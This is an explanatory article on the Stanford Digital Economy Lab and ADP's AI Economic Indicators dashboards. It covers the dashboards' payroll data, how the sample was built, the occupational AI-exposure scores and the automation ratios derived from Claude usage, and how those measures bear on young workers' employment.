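# The AI Economic Indicators: Stanford and ADP's trackers of AI, jobs and growth

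## What the AI Economic Indicators are and how they came about

The AI Economic Indicators are free online dashboards that track how artificial intelligence is spreading and how it is affecting jobs and economic growth, mostly in the United States. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched them on June 10, 2026, and said in its announcement that they were for policymakers, researchers, employers and workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The economist Erik Brynjolfsson directs the lab, which is a research group within Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

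Three dashboards went online that day. The Canaries Dashboard follows employment in payroll records, split by workers' age and by how much of their work AI could speed up. The Takeoff Tracker, which the lab has since renamed the Transformation Tracker, looks for signs that AI is pushing the whole economy into much faster growth. It follows twelve national data series, including productivity growth and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The Adoption Monitor brings together other researchers' surveys of how many people and firms use AI. The lab describes the first two as monthly, while updates to the Adoption Monitor depend on when the surveys come out.

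ADP is a partner in only one of the three dashboards, the Canaries Dashboard. It is the largest payroll provider in the United States and handles pay for more than 26 million people, about one worker in six. Chief economist Nela Richardson leads its economics arm, ADP Research. The other two dashboards don't use ADP's payroll data, so a flaw in the payroll sample would not affect them.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* page lists five questions that the project sets itself:

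1. How does AI affect employment and wages across occupations and groups of workers?
2. Do those effects show up in broad measures such as productivity and GDP?
3. Do ordinary economic measures capture what consumers gain from AI, or does that take new ones?
4. How are the skills that jobs require changing?
5. How, and how much, do people use AI to complement human labor or to replace it?

The indicators cover these questions unevenly. The Canaries Dashboard covers the first, though its charts so far show employment but not wages, and the Transformation Tracker covers the second. The Adoption Monitor covers the fifth, as does a part of the Canaries Dashboard that sorts occupations by how people use AI in them. Consumer gains got a dashboard only after the launch, and skills still have none. The closest work on skills is a separate ADP and Stanford project on the tasks that make up jobs, which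 produced its first result in July 2026. In a selected sample of information technology jobs, Richardson and Wang found higher pay clustered around design and evaluation tasks and lower pay around maintenance and monitoring. They also found that employers value some of these tasks less than they did before 2022.

### The basic terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the lab uses that month as the starting point for its employment charts. Workplace use took much longer to build up. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of American adults reported using such tools at work by mid-2025. A drop in hiring that began in early 2023 is therefore harder to attribute to AI than one that began a year or two later.

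AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could speed up. Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote that paper, explains in his slides *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) that exposure depends on which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders score near the top, while home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, score near the bottom. The score doesn't measure whether anyone in the job uses AI, so a proofreader whose employer forbids ChatGPT has the same exposure as one whose employer pays for it.

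The lab ranks occupations by their exposure to AI and divides them into five groups, called exposure quintiles. Each quintile has the same number of occupations, but not necessarily the same number of workers. The lab also groups workers by age. Most of the public debate is about the youngest group, workers aged 22 to 25, whom the lab calls early-career workers.

The employment index is a group's headcount divided by its headcount in a base month. If a group had 50,000 workers in November 2022 and has 47,000 now, its index is 0.94. The index lets readers compare large and small groups on the same chart, but it doesn't show which group is larger.

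The relative shortfall is how far a group's employment is below what it would be if it had grown as fast as a comparison group's. Suppose 1,000 young people work in highly exposed jobs in November 2022 and another 1,000 in less exposed ones, and that by 2026 the numbers are 900 and 1,200. If the exposed group had grown as fast as the other, it would also number 1,200. It is 300 short of that, a relative shortfall of 25%, although its headcount has fallen by only 10%. Even if the exposed group had lost no jobs and stayed at 1,000, its relative shortfall would be about 17%.

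### Why the lab did not wait for official statistics

Brynjolfsson justifies the project by saying that the country is "flying blind", partly because official data arrive late. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, the most complete official count of American jobs, draws on tax records and covers nearly all employment, but it is quarterly. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey behind the unemployment rate, is monthly, but its sample includes few people in narrow groups such as 22- to 25-year-olds who work in customer service. Payroll records let the lab follow more than 730 occupations every month, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the research note that accompanies the launch.

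The other part is about what official statistics count. They count jobs, while AI changes work task by task. A bookkeeper who hands half the week's reconciling to a chatbot still counts as one bookkeeper, and the change shows up only if the firm later hires fewer of them. GDP also measures things by what people pay for them, so a free chatbot adds little to it, however much its users would miss it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab argued in the launch announcement that, for these reasons, real shifts, good or bad, can go unnoticed or be noticed late.

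This is a fair description of the gap, although "flying blind" is a bit strong. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that a Census Bureau study of government administrative records found broadly consistent raw patterns by age and industry. Official records can therefore pick up such a change, though with less occupational detail. Payroll data also have limits, since the firms in the Canaries sample are not a cross-section of the American economy. The lab presents the dashboard as a complement to nationally representative data, not a replacement.

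### From one paper to a monthly release

ADP Research and the lab worked together before the dashboards existed. In 2022 they developed a new method for the ADP National Employment Report, ADP's monthly estimate of private-sector employment, according to ADP Research's *Partnerships* page. That work was not specifically about AI.

The AI work became public in late August 2025, when Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Ruyu Chen released the first version of their payroll paper. Its title refers to the canaries that miners once took underground because gas would overcome the birds before it overcame people. In the paper, the canaries are early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, whose employment had declined relative to that of other workers. Richardson devoted a column to the paper on August 26.

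Critics quickly offered other explanations. In the *Fortune* article *'It's not going away'*, Lichtenberg (2026) recalls that economists at Google attributed the pattern to interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology firms, remote work or leftover noise from the pandemic. The three authors kept extending the data, releasing a new version in November 2025, with records through September, and a further update in February 2026. If the dispute is partly about whether the pattern will last, a monthly series helps settle it better than another revision of a paper, so a dashboard was in a sense the next step. Brynjolfsson told Lichtenberg, "Whatever it is, it's not going away," which leaves the cause open. Persistence is evidence against a passing blip, but much weaker evidence that AI, rather than another slow-moving cause, is responsible.

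In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, ADP Research announced a wider partnership with the lab. This partnership led to the study of tasks in information technology jobs. The indicators launched on June 10 with payroll data through April. On July 22 the lab published June's data and held an online briefing, where Brynjolfsson, Richardson, Chandar, Chen and the lab's research manager, Connacher Murphy, went through the results and took questions. ADP Research began publishing its own monthly summaries with the same release. By then, the delay between the end of a month and the publication of its data had fallen to about three weeks. The lab has since scheduled new releases for the third Wednesday after the first Monday of each month.

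In the summer, the lab renamed the Takeoff Tracker the Transformation Tracker, and the August 10 version of its research note uses the new name. Although the new name sounds milder, the lab defines transformation as explosive economic growth driven by AI. On August 12, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published a revision of their paper with data through June 2026, in which they expressed the main finding as a relative shortfall of 19%.

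The latest release of the Canaries Dashboard is dated October 21, 2026. The dashboard now has a section that compares women and men, a comparison the launch research note did not include.

### The fourth dashboard

The largest addition since the launch is a measure of what consumers gain, the third of the five questions. The lab calls it GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. It estimates consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that Americans' surplus from generative AI was $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% from $116 billion a year earlier.

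The method starts by asking users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for $10, $100 or $200. The smallest sum a person would take is their willingness to accept. Someone who gives up a paid subscription also saves the fee, and presumably considers this when answering, so the lab treats the answer as already net of the fee. It then multiplies the average answer by the estimated number of users in the country.

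Because the total is a product of two numbers, the lab can split its growth into parts. Write W for the average value per user and U for the number of users, with a zero for the earlier date. The change in the total is then

U₀ × (change in W) + W₀ × (change in U) + (change in W) × (change in U).

The first term is growth from people valuing the tools more, the second is growth from new users, and the third is nonzero only when both have changed. From July 2025 to March 2026, most of the increase came from higher valuations. Between March and July 2026, valuations fell slightly and user growth became the main source of the increase.

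The dollar figures deserve some caution. The lab surveyed 1,500 people in the first round and 2,000 in each of the next two, all through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. It set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but these do not correct for the likelihood that people who earn money from online tasks are keener on AI tools than other people. The average answer is also far above the median, which suggests that a few enthusiasts account for much of the total. The direction of change is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, since the lab put its question to the same kind of panel each time.

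Christie Ko, the lab's executive director, called the launch version "the tip of the iceberg". The lab plans to add more and to house this work in a new Stanford AI Economics Observatory.

### Who runs it and who pays

Murphy's job is to turn the lab's research into measures it can update regularly. Chandar, a labor economist, and Chen, a research scientist, bring the payroll work from their paper with Brynjolfsson to the indicators. Phil Trammell, who works on the theory of growth under very advanced AI, is on the research team for the Transformation Tracker. Richardson is the key person on the ADP side.

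*Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, Richardson's column on the launch, presents the joint dashboard as the first career-focused measure of AI's impact on the labor market. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is more modest in its notes on method, saying that the dashboard measures a correlation between exposure scores and employment, "rather than a causal link between the two." The lab's description is more accurate, because payroll records don't show why a firm did not hire someone.

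The funding comes from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Siegel Family Endowment and individual donors. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is also a major funder of research on the risks of advanced AI. ADP contributes to the Canaries Dashboard by providing access to its records in anonymized form.

Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest in the field. He co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures AI in firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab discloses this in his biography, including the one on the page for its *Tracking AI's Impact* (2026) briefing. Such a company does better when employers believe that AI's effects are large and hard to see. This isn't evidence that the charts are slanted, but it is a reason to care whether outsiders can check them. Much of the Transformation Tracker uses public statistics that anyone can download,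 while the individual pay records behind the Canaries Dashboard belong to ADP.

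## Payroll records: what the ADP data cover and leave out

Every chart on the Canaries Dashboard is based on ADP's payroll records, which were not designed for research. The records are available quickly and separate workers into hundreds of occupations, but they cover only ADP's clients, and the lab uses data on fewer than a fifth of the workers in them.

The researchers see each worker's employer, year of birth, job title and annual base pay. ADP replaces the employer's name with an anonymous identifier. It also withholds the exact date of birth for privacy, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the month from the distribution of birth months in the American population. Someone born in 2000 leaves the 22-to-25 group in 2026, but the estimated date can be months off. This blurs the age groups slightly, though there is no obvious reason it would do so more in exposed jobs than in others.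 Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares, so it is a poor guide to what a sales representative or a senior software engineer earns.

Job titles take the most work to process. ADP has more than 7,000 standardized titles, from "search engine optimization specialist" to "plant documentation control specialist". Its researchers use the job description, industry and location to match each title to a code in the Standard Occupational Classification, the federal list of occupations. The code links a worker to an exposure score. If the researchers assign a title the wrong code, everyone who holds it can end up in the wrong exposure quintile.

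A payroll record also ends when the job does. If a 24-year-old disappears from a firm's payroll, the researchers can't tell whether the firm laid her off, she resigned, or she took a better job at a company that uses another payroll provider. People who have never had a job don't appear at all.

### Why payroll data are quick and detailed

The government's monthly jobs report uses the Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks employers how many people they paid in a given week. The survey's response rate fell from 61% in April 2015 to 42.6% in March 2025, according to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*, and the BLS issues no jobs report during a government shutdown such as the one in 2025. Each ADP payroll run updates the company's database, so ADP has the figures as soon as people get paid, without surveying employers.

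The payroll records are also much more detailed. The CES asks employers for headcounts, not for each worker's age and occupation. The CPS records both, but it reaches only about 60,000 households a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in its sample in any month. With a count of 36, the typical error from chance is about 6 (the square root), or 17%, which is enough to hide a 10% decline. CPS estimates for such groups often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next. The ADP sample contained 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month, according to the November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper.

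But a larger sample reduces only random error. If its firms differ systematically from other firms, adding more firms of the same kind won't remove the bias.

### From 26 million workers to 4.6 million

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses ADP's records only for firms that appear throughout a five-year window, and only for workers in those firms who have an occupation code. At launch, this left 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million such workers in November 2022.

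ADP runs payroll for more than 500,000 employers, according to the Pew Research Center, so the sample includes roughly one in twenty of them. The sampled firms tend to be large, with an average of about 184 workers with a code, compared with around 50 workers across all ADP clients.

The sample also leans toward work exposed to AI. In November 2022, 38.3% of its workers (about 1.8 million people) were in the most exposed quintile of occupations, and 6.4% (just under 300,000) were in the least exposed. Some imbalance would appear in any data, because occupations differ greatly in size. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find more employment in highly exposed occupations in their ADP sample than in national household surveys.

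The five-year window moves forward every month. The launch data ran from May 2021 to April 2026, and the next window runs from June 2021 to May 2026. A firm that joined ADP in June 2021 then enters the sample with its whole history, and a firm that left in May 2026 drops out along with all its past data. Past points on a chart can therefore shift slightly between releases, even without new information about those months.

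By November 2027, the lab will also have to lengthen the five-year window or choose another base month for its charts. A five-year window ending that month starts in December 2022, one month after the current base month.

The paper behind the dashboard uses a fixed start date of January 2021, so the version with data through June 2026 includes only firms with five and a half years of unbroken records. It also includes only full-time workers under 70, though the authors report similar results when they add part-time and temporary staff.

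The second cut removes workers without occupation codes. Job titles are missing for about 30% of workers, and dropping these workers could bias the results unless the titles are missing at random, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove. They found that the trend in missing codes differs little by age but more by industry. In the August 2026 version, they filled gaps with each worker's most recent code or, if there was none, the next one.

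The method used to fill missing codes affects the size of the decline. For workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile, employment in June 2026 was 8% below its November 2022 level with no filling, 7% below with earlier codes only, and 12% below with both earlier and later codes. The authors describe the declines in the filled series as slightly larger, which seems too mild for a change from 8% to 12%. One possible reason for the larger decline is that later codes can fill gaps in 2022 but not in the final month, which has no later records yet, so filling would add more workers to the start of the series than to the end. This should lower measured growth for every exposure group, so it probably distorts comparisons between groups less than the trend for any single group. Employment in the least exposed groups grows under all three methods.

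### What a fixed set of firms hides

The lab tracks a fixed set of firms because ADP constantly gains and loses clients, and a lost client would otherwise look like lost jobs. An invented town with four firms illustrates this problem and the drawback of the solution. The numbers are counts of young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

| Firm | November 2022 | June 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
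| A | 100 | 90 | Stays with ADP throughout |
| B | 40 | 0 | Uses ADP, closes in 2024 |
| C | 0 | 30 | Opens in 2023, uses ADP |
| D | 60 | 66 | Leaves ADP for a rival in 2024 |

Employment in the whole town falls from 200 to 186, or 7%. If ADP counted all its clients' workers, it would find 200 in 2022 and 120 in 2026, a fall of 40%, largely because firm D left ADP. The lab's method keeps only firm A and gives a fall of 10%.

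That is much closer to the truth, but partly by luck. The fixed sample misses the 40 jobs lost at firm B and the 30 added at firm C, and these errors largely offset each other. Firm D happens to be growing, but a firm that changes its payroll provider could just as well be shrinking. If firm C had hired 5 people instead of 30, the town's true decline would be almost 20%, and the fixed sample would understate it.

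An omission distorts the measured gap between more and less exposed workers only if it affects the two groups differently. If large, established companies stopped hiring young analysts and new companies hired them instead, the fixed sample would overstate the national shortfall in their employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this possibility seriously because applications to start new businesses are well above their pre-pandemic level. They also cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs. If so, those firms wouldn't hire many beginners. The sample would instead understate the shortfall if the firms that shut down had employed mostly exposed young workers.

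The authors reran their main comparison, allowing firms to enter and leave the sample, and found a similar pattern by age and exposure. This is only partly reassuring, because ADP's data include few small new businesses even without the five-year rule.

Total employment is far more sensitive to how researchers treat firms that enter or leave the data. From November 2022 to June 2026, it grew by 6.3% in the paper's fixed set of firms but fell by 3.7% when firms could enter and leave the sample. Official payroll employment grew by 3.1%. A rising line on the dashboard is therefore not evidence that the same kind of employment is rising nationally.

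### The National Employment Report and the tax records

ADP's well-known monthly National Employment Report also draws on the company's payroll data, but ADP builds it quite differently from the AI Economic Indicators, as Brynjolfsson and Richardson explain in *How representative is ADP employment data?* (October 2025).

The report doesn't require five years of history or an occupation code. ADP counts everyone on its clients' payrolls in the week that contains the 12th of the month, including people who received no pay that week. It groups them by industry, state and size of employer, and reweights each group to match the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW). Construction, for example, makes up 4.6% of the workers in ADP's data but 6.1% of private-sector workers in the QCEW. To match that share alone, ADP would count each construction worker about 1.3 times. ADP also corrects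 for growth, because its clients tend to grow faster than other employers. The two authors suggest that firms able to outsource their payroll are likely to be more profitable.

The Canaries sample gets neither correction. The QCEW's tax records cover nearly every job, but they couldn't replace the sample because the published data break employment down by industry, employer size and place, not by age or occupation. The data also come out five or six months after the end of each quarter.

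Before reweighting, ADP's data are reasonably close to the QCEW in most industries. The biggest exception is manufacturing, which accounts for 9% of ADP's payroll accounts but 3.5% of workplaces in the QCEW. ADP's clients are also larger than average and more concentrated in the Northeast. Employers with fewer than 50 people account for 32.4% of the workers in ADP's data and 43.9% in the QCEW. The figure is below 3% in the BLS survey sample, but this is less of a problem than it would otherwise be because the BLS also weights its sample before publishing estimates.

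Brynjolfsson and Richardson conclude that the National Employment Report, once ADP has reweighted it, is representative of American employment overall. As further support, they note that in the first half of 2025 the BLS cut its estimates by about 488,000 jobs in total, while ADP's revisions came to a net 2,000. After those cuts, the two counts of jobs added were 14,000 apart.

Both authors help produce the report, and their test covers only six months. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, finds that revisions to the BLS survey tend to be small, though they have grown in recent years. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, compared the monthly changes in the two series since April 2010 and found a real but loose relationship, with ADP's changes accounting for 58% of the variation in the official ones. Some disagreement between sources is normal, since they define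 employment differently. During the 2025 shutdown, two private sources differed by 100,000 jobs, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*.

A favorable assessment of the National Employment Report doesn't apply to the Canaries sample. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns in its research note that the sample isn't representative even of all employers that use ADP.

### A smaller gap in the national survey

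The most important test of the sample is whether national data show the same gap in young workers' employment. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues published a comparison with the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. For workers aged 22 to 25, they subtracted employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the least exposed quintile from growth in the most exposed quintile. The result is a difference in percentage points, not the relative shortfall that the lab reports in its headlines.

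The difference was −13.2 points in the ADP sample and −2.2 points in the ACS, with a 95% confidence interval for the ACS from −5.5 to +1.1. On its own, the national survey is therefore compatible with no gap up to 2024. Restricting the ACS to full-time civilian employees gives a difference of −1.9 points, so its inclusion of other workers, such as the self-employed and part-timers, doesn't explain why its result is closer to zero than ADP's.

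They then split the comparison, still with full-time civilian employees, into five broad sectors.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap in points, ACS | Gap in points, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Manufacturing and other goods production | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
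| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

In professional services, information and finance, the ADP and ACS figures nearly agree. The confidence interval for the ACS figure is wide, from −35.3 to −7.2 points, but it excludes zero. This is the best evidence that the pattern exists outside ADP's data, and it comes from the office jobs that most people would expect AI to affect first.

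The ACS and ADP data disagree most in education, health and public administration. In the ACS, young workers in the most exposed jobs in these sectors do much better than those in the least exposed, while in the ADP data they do somewhat worse. ADP's thin coverage of government may be part of the reason, since public administration makes up only 1.5% of employment in the paper's sample. If schools, hospitals and public offices hired young people whom private firms turned away, the ACS would count them but the ADP sample would mostly miss them. The paper names such a shift to employers outside its sample as a particular concern.

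Another part of the disagreement comes from the ACS. The Census Bureau weights each respondent to represent many people, so that the survey's totals match its population estimates. For 2024 it substantially changed how it estimates net international migration, which altered the weights, mostly for people who live in someone else's household. Among young workers, 73% of those in the least exposed quintile live this way, compared with 62% in the most exposed, and the average weight of the least exposed fell more. The published figures may therefore understate growth in the least exposed jobs, and so understate the gap in growth between them and the most exposed jobs. The Census Bureau advises users to compare percentages and averages across these years rather than totals, where possible.

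As a check, the authors counted respondents without weighting them. The gap among full-time employees grew from −1.9 to −4.2 points, which reduced the difference from ADP from 11.2 to 8.9 points. On this measure, the weights explain about a fifth of the disagreement. In education, health and public administration, the ACS gap fell from +24.5 to +11.2 points but still had the opposite sign from ADP's. Raw counts are also flawed because they change when the Census Bureau reaches more or fewer households.

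Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the direction of the gap is consistent with national data, but its size appears specific to the ADP sample. The 19% headline figure describes young workers at established ADP clients, and applying it to all young Americans would probably exaggerate the shortfall.

### The planned sample and what outsiders can check

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to use an expanded and reweighted sample in future versions of the dashboard, but the October 21, 2026 release still used the original approach. A larger sample could bring in younger and smaller firms, and new weights could correct the tilt toward manufacturing and finance.

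Reweighting by sector alone probably wouldn't bring the ADP results into line with the ACS. The five ADP gaps in the table average about −13 points when weighted by each sector's share of young workers in the sample, and about −11 when weighted by the national shares. This calculation is rough, because exposed jobs are unevenly spread across sectors, but it suggests that most of the disagreement lies within sectors. The lab would need better coverage of the employers it now misses, especially in education, health and government.

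Anyone can download the occupation-level results behind the charts, recompute the indexes and compare them with public surveys, and the authors provide their code on request. But the individual records are private, so nobody outside the project can verify how ADP turned job titles into occupation codes, which firms passed the five-year test, or whether the missing codes distort the results. These steps can affect the findings. When the authors improved their matching of occupations and began to fill in missing codes, the raw patterns held up, but some regression estimates changed noticeably.

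Because ADP anonymizes its clients, the researchers can't find out which firms have adopted AI and compare them with the rest, which would be a more direct test than comparing occupations. ADP can review the paper before publication, but only to prevent the release of confidential information. ADP also supports the lab as a corporate affiliate and sponsors a separate research project there.

The dashboard can continue only as long as ADP keeps supplying the records, which the Stanford researchers access under a data-use agreement. ADP used to give the Federal Reserve some of its data for a quicker view of the economy, but it had stopped by November 2025, according to the Pew Research Center.

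## How occupations are scored for exposure to AI

Payroll records show who has a job but not what AI could do in it, so the lab takes exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). It cites the shorter version that *Science* published in 2024. Three of the paper's four authors were affiliated with OpenAI, and the fourth with the University of Pennsylvania.

### From tasks to a score

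The scoring starts with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The version Eloundou and colleagues used has 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs, with no loss of quality. They chose between three labels:

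- **E0, no exposure.** The model wouldn't halve the time. This includes tasks that need hands or a lot of contact in person.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone would halve the time, through an ordinary chat window. Examples are translating, editing and writing code.
- **E2, exposure with added software.** The chat window isn't enough, but a tool built on the model could halve the time, such as one that searches a company's own records.

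Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected actual time savings to fall short of the raters' estimates.

An E1 task scores 1, an E2 task 0.5 and an E0 task 0. The half point reflects the extra investment that new software takes. O*NET also marks tasks as core or supplemental, and core tasks count double. An occupation's score, called β (beta), is the weighted average:

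β = sum of (weight × task score) ÷ sum of weights

The table shows an allergist with four tasks. The raters' instructions give prescribing medication as an example of E2, because a model can suggest a prescription but a doctor must decide. Everything else in the table is invented.

| Task | Type | Label | Task score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe medication | Core | E2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
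| Perform skin tests | Core | E0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Write to the referring doctor | Core | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Draft a leaflet for patients | Supplemental | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 7 and the last column to 4, so β is 4/7, or 0.57. If only E1 tasks counted, the score would be 0.43, and if E2 tasks counted in full, it would be 0.71. This choice also greatly changes estimates for the whole economy. The *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks exposed to a model with a simple interface, and just over 46% do once current and likely future software is counted too.

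The formula treats all core tasks as equally important and doesn't account for how many hours each one takes, so a β of 0.57 doesn't mean that AI could do 57% of the allergist's work. The authors admit that this approach produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

### People and GPT-4 as raters

Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The human raters mostly labeled general work activities that many occupations share, usually without knowing which occupations were involved. The researchers then applied these labels to the tasks. GPT-4 rated every task and was shown the occupation it belonged to. The paper reports separate scores from the two sets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the GPT-4 version of β, so their exposure groups are based on a language model's ratings of what language models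 can do.

People and GPT-4 chose the same label for 65.6% of tasks, compared with about 39% expected by chance given how often each label came up. Their agreement on whether a chatbot is enough by itself (E1) was much closer to chance. They matched on 80.8% of tasks, but chance alone would produce about 75% because both put only about 15% of tasks in E1. The line between E1 and E2, which is worth half a point per task, is therefore the least reliable part of the score.

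Rewording GPT-4's instructions also changed 24% of its labels and lowered the average occupation score from 0.33 to 0.26. Models have since become better at this kind of work. *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) compared GPT with people on more than 1,000 labeling tasks and found it generally indistinguishable from human evaluators, regardless of the exact prompting strategy. But those tasks involved describing texts, such as rating how favorable a speech is to innovation. Judging how much time a tool would save an allergist is harder, and human raters who aren't allergists may get it wrong too.

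Many errors in rating individual tasks cancel out when the ratings are averaged by occupation, and at that level the human and GPT-4 ratings agree fairly well. But their lists of the five most exposed occupations don't overlap. The human list is survey researchers, writers, interpreters, public relations specialists and animal scientists. GPT-4's list is mathematicians, blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks. The order at the top matters little to the dashboard because the lab uses the scores only to sort occupations into five broad groups.

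### Why the quintiles differ so much in size

The lab ranks its 730 or so occupations by β and divides them into quintiles of about 146, from least to most exposed. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the fifth quintile, marketing and sales managers in the fourth, production supervisors in the third and stock clerks in the second. Home health aides are in both the first and second quintiles because the lab combines several occupation codes under that name.

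Because each occupation counts once, whatever its size, the quintiles' shares of sampled workers in November 2022 were very uneven:

| Exposure quintile | Share of occupations | Share of workers in the Canaries sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | 20% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 27.7% |
| 5 (most exposed) | 20% | 38.3% |

In the sample of 4.6 million workers, the average occupation had about 12,000 workers in the top quintile and about 2,000 in the bottom quintile. This is partly because the federal list of occupations divides some manual work very finely. The 34 occupations in which Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks include separate entries for construction helpers who assist carpenters, roofers, painters, plumbers and bricklayers. Customer service representatives have a single entry, whether they work for a bank or an airline. The tilt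 of ADP's sample toward office work, described in the previous section, widens the difference.

If the lab instead put equal numbers of workers in each group, the bottom group would include nearly all of the two lowest quintiles, which together make up 20.1% of the sample. The top group would be only about half the size of the current top quintile. Neither method is wrong, but the lab's method makes the bottom comparison group so small that a few occupations can move its line on the chart.

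The quintiles also don't show how far apart the scores are. In the GPT-4 ratings, the bottom quarter of occupations runs from 0 to 0.13 and the top quarter from 0.50 to 1.00. Two occupations in the top group can therefore differ far more than two that fall just on either side of a boundary.

### Sorting conversations with Claude

The lab's second measure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. The researchers drew a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of the Claude website in December 2024 and January 2025. An automated tool running on Claude matched each conversation to the closest O*NET task, working down a tree from broad categories to specific ones because there are nearly 20,000 tasks. To protect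 privacy, the researchers kept only tasks with at least 15 conversations from at least five users.

Claude also classified how each person was using it. Two patterns count as automation. In directive use, the person hands over the whole task, and in feedback loops, the person mostly passes back results such as error messages. The three augmentation patterns are working on a draft together, learning about a subject, and asking Claude to check one's own work. Conversations that fit none of these go into a sixth category.

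A table in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, gives the shares for one teaching task, preparing and grading tests. Directive use made up 58.1% of conversations and feedback loops 3.9%, so 62% were automation. The three augmentation patterns made up 36%, and the remaining 2% had been filtered out. An occupation's automation ratio is the share of all Claude use matched to its tasks that is automation, and its augmentation ratio is the share that is augmentation. The two needn't add up to 100%, so the lab charts them separately. Occupations with no observed use form their own group.

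In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the occupations with enough data had an automation ratio of zero. This meant they couldn't form five equal groups, so they merged the bottom two. The automation charts therefore distinguish least well among occupations where people delegate little to AI.

### What one company's data can miss

Anthropic can see the conversation but not the user's job or what happens to the answer. Handa and colleagues point out that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people who want advice about their own diet. Both count as use in the dietitian's occupation. If a lawyer asks for a complete contract and then rewrites every clause, the conversation still looks like automation. A manager refining a report with Claude looks like augmentation, even if the manager no longer needs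 an assistant.

The ratio also depends heavily on which customers are in the data. The original study left out businesses. In September 2025, Anthropic reported automation in 77% of business use through its API, which lets companies connect their own software to Claude, compared with about half of use on the website. If the firms cutting entry-level jobs are the ones building Claude into their systems, data from the website would miss the most relevant use.

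Work also moves between the website and the API. Coding made up 35% of use in February 2026 and was increasingly shifting to the API, according to The Decoder's account of the March 2026 edition, which the lab cites in its research note. That shift alone can lower the website's automation ratio for programmers, even if they are delegating more work overall. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) shows that when any ratio changes, readers need the underlying counts to tell whether the numerator or the denominator moved. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) made comparisons over time harder still by changing the sampling and adding a classifier.

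Other companies' models may attract different users. Claude has long been popular with programmers, and computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of conversations in the original study. The ratios are probably most reliable for occupations with many conversations, such as these, and least reliable for those just above the privacy threshold.

### Ratings from early 2023

The exposure scores are older than the usage data, and AI has changed a lot since Eloundou and colleagues produced them. Raters imagined a model that could handle about 2,000 words of context and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it. Summarizing a longer document or looking up a current fact needed extra software, so raters scored those tasks E2. Ordinary chatbots can now do both, so many E2 tasks should be E1.

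Higher scores would change the quintiles only if some occupations rose more than others, and those built around long documents or current information would probably gain on those already near the top. The 50% threshold is also outdated, because it doesn't distinguish a tool that halves the time a worker needs from one that delivers the finished work. In a 2025 OpenAI test, industry experts compared work by AI models and human professionals without knowing which was which. They rated the best models' work as equal or better in about half of 220 tasks, according to The Decoder, and models have improved a great deal since.

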